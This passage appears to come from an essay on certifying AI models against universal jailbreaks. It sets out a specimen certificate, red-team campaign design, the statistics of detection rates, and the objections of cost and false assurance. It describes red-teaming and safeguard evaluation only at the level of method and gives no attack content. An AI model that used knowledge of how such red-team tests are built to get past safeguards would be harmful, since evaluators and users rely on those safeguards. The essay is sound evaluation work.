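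If a red team finds nothing in 60 hours, that supports only the premise that similar testers would usually need longer. The developer has to justify separately the premises that real attackers are no more skilled, that they won't share a jailbreak, and that the developer would notice and fix one quickly. A safety case makes these premises explicit, so a critic can challenge the weakest one instead of arguing over whether the model is "safe".

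### A certificate that readers could check

A certificate should give readers enough information to make the same calculation. This specimen describes an imaginary model:

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Version | Model X 3.2 with safeguards build 118, as sold to the public |
| Property | Resists universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons requests in English |
| Attacker | Small teams of experts with public tools, but not insiders or governments |
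| Access | Unlimited queries, the design of the safeguards, and a copy with one classifier removed |
| Effort | Three campaigns of 400 hours each, by teams the issuer chose, with every campaign registered in advance |
| Definition of a break | Usable answers to at least 15 of 20 questions, graded by experts who don't know which system wrote them |
| Detection rate | A 40-hour version of the campaign broke 9 of 10 flawed control systems and reported breaks in 1 of 10 sound ones |
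| Held-out items | 16 of the 20 questions (80%) were new to the developer |
| Replications | One of the three campaigns, by a team with different methods and funding |
| Expiry | Four months after issue |
| Void if | Someone confirms a break, the developer changes the model or loosens the safeguards, the questions leak, or an unregistered campaign comes to light |

As in Kaur's example, these rates mean that one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine, but ten systems of each kind give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to nearly 100% for the detection rate, and near zero to about 45% for the false alarm rate. At the cautious end of both intervals, the factor is only about 1.2. The issuer should print the range beside the headline figure, and should not apply the factor again for the second and third campaigns unless it can show that the teams don't share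 blind spots.

The expiry date should depend on how long such claims usually last. If similar systems went a year on average before somebody found a universal jailbreak, and the risk were the same every month, about 72% would still be unbroken after four months and 37% after twelve. Issuers could replace this made-up average with a real one by recording what happened to every system they certified.

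Cancelling a certificate after any change would discourage developers from fixing flaws, as the delay over Infineon's patch suggests. An issuer could let a developer make an urgent fix immediately if the developer describes the change publicly and has the new version retested within, say, 30 days. A change that makes the system refuse less should void the certificate immediately.

### Is this worth the cost?

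One objection is that AI companies release models too quickly for this kind of certification. Roche observes that certification delays leave chip makers selling hardware that can look outdated. Three months of testing would have taken up most of the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Another objection is that a small company adapting someone else's model can't afford several expert teams.

The specimen would take about 2,000 hours of attacks, with 1,200 for the three campaigns and 800 for the controls. Anthropic's first bounty took more than 3,000 hours. Hired experts cost more per hour than bounty participants, whom the company pays only if they succeed, but a large developer could clearly afford them. Several teams could work at the same time before the release date.

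Issuers could reduce the cost further by sharing control systems. If they pooled 60 flawed and 60 sound ones and found the same 90% and 10% rates, the cautious estimate would rise from about 1.2 to nearly 4. Building and testing that many would be expensive for one company but not for ten sharing the cost. A small company could rely on the underlying model's certificate and pay only to test what it had changed. Smartcard evaluators already reuse chip certificates this way, and ENISA expects a product built on a certified chip to need one to three person-months of testing. However, products that share a component also share its flaws, as happened to Infineon's customers.

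False assurance is a more serious objection. Few buyers will read eleven entries, and many will see only a badge. The people who write the argument may also stop thinking about it. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A certificate can also discourage outsiders who might have found the flaw, as Schneier feared for his client's cipher.

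Issuers can limit this danger but not remove it. They can state the attacker and expiry date on every badge, pay outsiders to attack certified systems throughout the certificate's life, and publish how many of their past certificates turned out to be wrong. An issuer that can't give a detection rate should publish a test report that doesn't use the word "certified".
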